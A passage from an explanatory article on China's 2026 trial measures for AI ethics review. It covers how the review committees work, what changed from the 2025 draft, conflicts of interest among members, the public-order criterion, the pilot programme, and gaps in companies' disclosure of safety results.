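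If a company replaces an AI companion's model every two months, six versions could come into service between annual reviews. The project leader must report changes in ethical risk as they happen, but has to recognise them first. Developers might see a warmer, more attentive model as an improvement, even though it could make people dependent. If the company reports no major change, two committee members can carry out the annual review without a full meeting. The committee could tell the company to report every change of model instead of relying on the company to judge which changes matter.

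Geopolitechs compares this continuing supervision to the regulation of medicines. In both, approval isn't permanent, but a drug company doesn't usually set up the body that licenses its drugs.

### What changed from the draft

The departments published a draft on 7 August 2025 and accepted comments until 22 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The basic procedure, the three possible decisions and the re-examination list stayed almost the same, but several details changed.

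| Subject | 2025 draft | 2026 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to have a committee | Organisations with "the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that the 2023 rules oblige to have one |
| Risk assessment | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use |
| Review criteria | No separate heading for privacy | Privacy added, and human well-being placed first |
| Service centres | No ban on handling both reviews of a project | The same centre can't do both |
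| Laws on violations | Names one law | Names four |

The new limit on service centres is a clear improvement, because a centre that re-examined its own work would have a reason to approve it. The change to the first row also closes a loophole, since a company could have claimed it lacked the means to set up a committee.

By contrast, removing "misuse and abuse" from the draft reduced what a company must consider. A fraudster could use the companion to befriend lonely people and ask them for money, and the draft would have required the company to consider this. Under the final text, a committee can still ask about it, but a company can submit a complete application that leaves it out. Microsoft's voluntary internal review does cover foreseeable misuse.

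### Who holds the power to refuse

Unlike the Zurich committee's advice, a Chinese committee's refusal is binding. It is a violation to start without approval, forge an approval or go beyond what the committee approved. That last rule would cover researchers who switched to personalised arguments after their review, as the Zurich team did.

SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* that the measures have no penalties of their own. They refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress, so the punishment for skipping a review depends on those laws. Each organisation is the first to investigate violations by its own staff, but a higher authority takes over if the organisation or its head is under suspicion.

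Committee members may also face pressure to approve their employer's projects. In Hangzhou, six of the seven could work for the company, and the companion might be its most important product. Even if none of them were running the project, voting no would mean refusing something their employer wanted to sell. The rules require members to withdraw when they have a conflict of interest and provide for punishment if they abuse their position or neglect their duty. Neither set of rules expressly protects a member from losing her job or being denied reappointment for voting no.

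A simple remedy would be to require that outsiders make up at least two of the five people at any meeting. With five people present, approval takes four votes, so the outsiders could block a project by voting against it together. A service centre avoids having employees judge their employer, but the company commissions the centre, and the local authority that supervises it may be keen to attract AI companies.

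Because the committee has this power, it also matters whose interests it serves. The measures treat public order as an ethical matter but don't define it. Public order isn't one of the six criteria, but a risk to it is enough to bring a project into review. CSET's summary of the draft describes the committees' job as confirming that technology doesn't endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order".

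CSET's description is blunter than the text but seems fair, given that the re-examination list specifically includes systems that can mobilise opinion. A committee might cite public order to block a chatbot that would spread panic during a flood, and ethics committees in many countries would probably agree. It might equally block one that helped delivery drivers to organise a strike, even though the measures also direct committees to guard against "algorithmic exploitation". Blocking that chatbot would protect the authorities from its users. The objection applies less to reviews of dangerous medical software or a manipulative AI companion, where the same committee could still do useful work.

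### The pilot programme and its results

On 9 May 2026, the industry ministry announced a pilot programme to run from 1 June to 30 November. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names emotional dependence as one of the risks that prompted it, which suggests that officials had products like the companion in mind. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, participating provinces choose one or two cities, which help organisations to form committees, set up service centres and try out the procedure on real projects. The provincial authorities must conduct at least three expert reviews. The programme should also produce more than five standards and a database of ethical risks.

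Three expert reviews can reveal that a form is confusing, but they can't show whether panels catch bad decisions. The ministry could learn more by giving the same application to several committees and comparing their answers. The ministry also offers publicity, favourable policies and funding to regions that do well. If it judges regions by the number of reviews they complete, they will have a reason to review easy projects quickly.

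The ministry said at a press conference on 26 August that several cities were carrying out reviews (姜, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, 2026). There appears to be no public count of committees formed under the measures, projects refused or penalties imposed. In November, scholars founded a national society for science and technology ethics at Fudan University in Shanghai (WAM, *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation*, 2026). The society is meant to give advice and help develop norms, so it won't provide those figures by itself.

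China does enforce other rules on AI. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reports that the internet regulator removed more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase of a campaign that began in April. The violations included problems with registration, content filtering and labelling. The removals show that the authorities can act on a large scale, but they are not evidence that any product was removed because its owner avoided an ethics committee.

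Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence that committees see either. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies. The companies published safety results specific to the model for only 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent, and for only nine by the time of release. SemiAnalysis warns that companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The study also goes back to 2021, so most of its period predates the measures.

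The government should soon know more than the public about the committees' work. Organisations must register their committees on a national platform within 30 days of forming them and report on the previous year's work by 31 March. The first reports to cover the new measures are due by 31 March 2027. Under the 2023 rules, committees must publish their procedures but need not publish their decisions.
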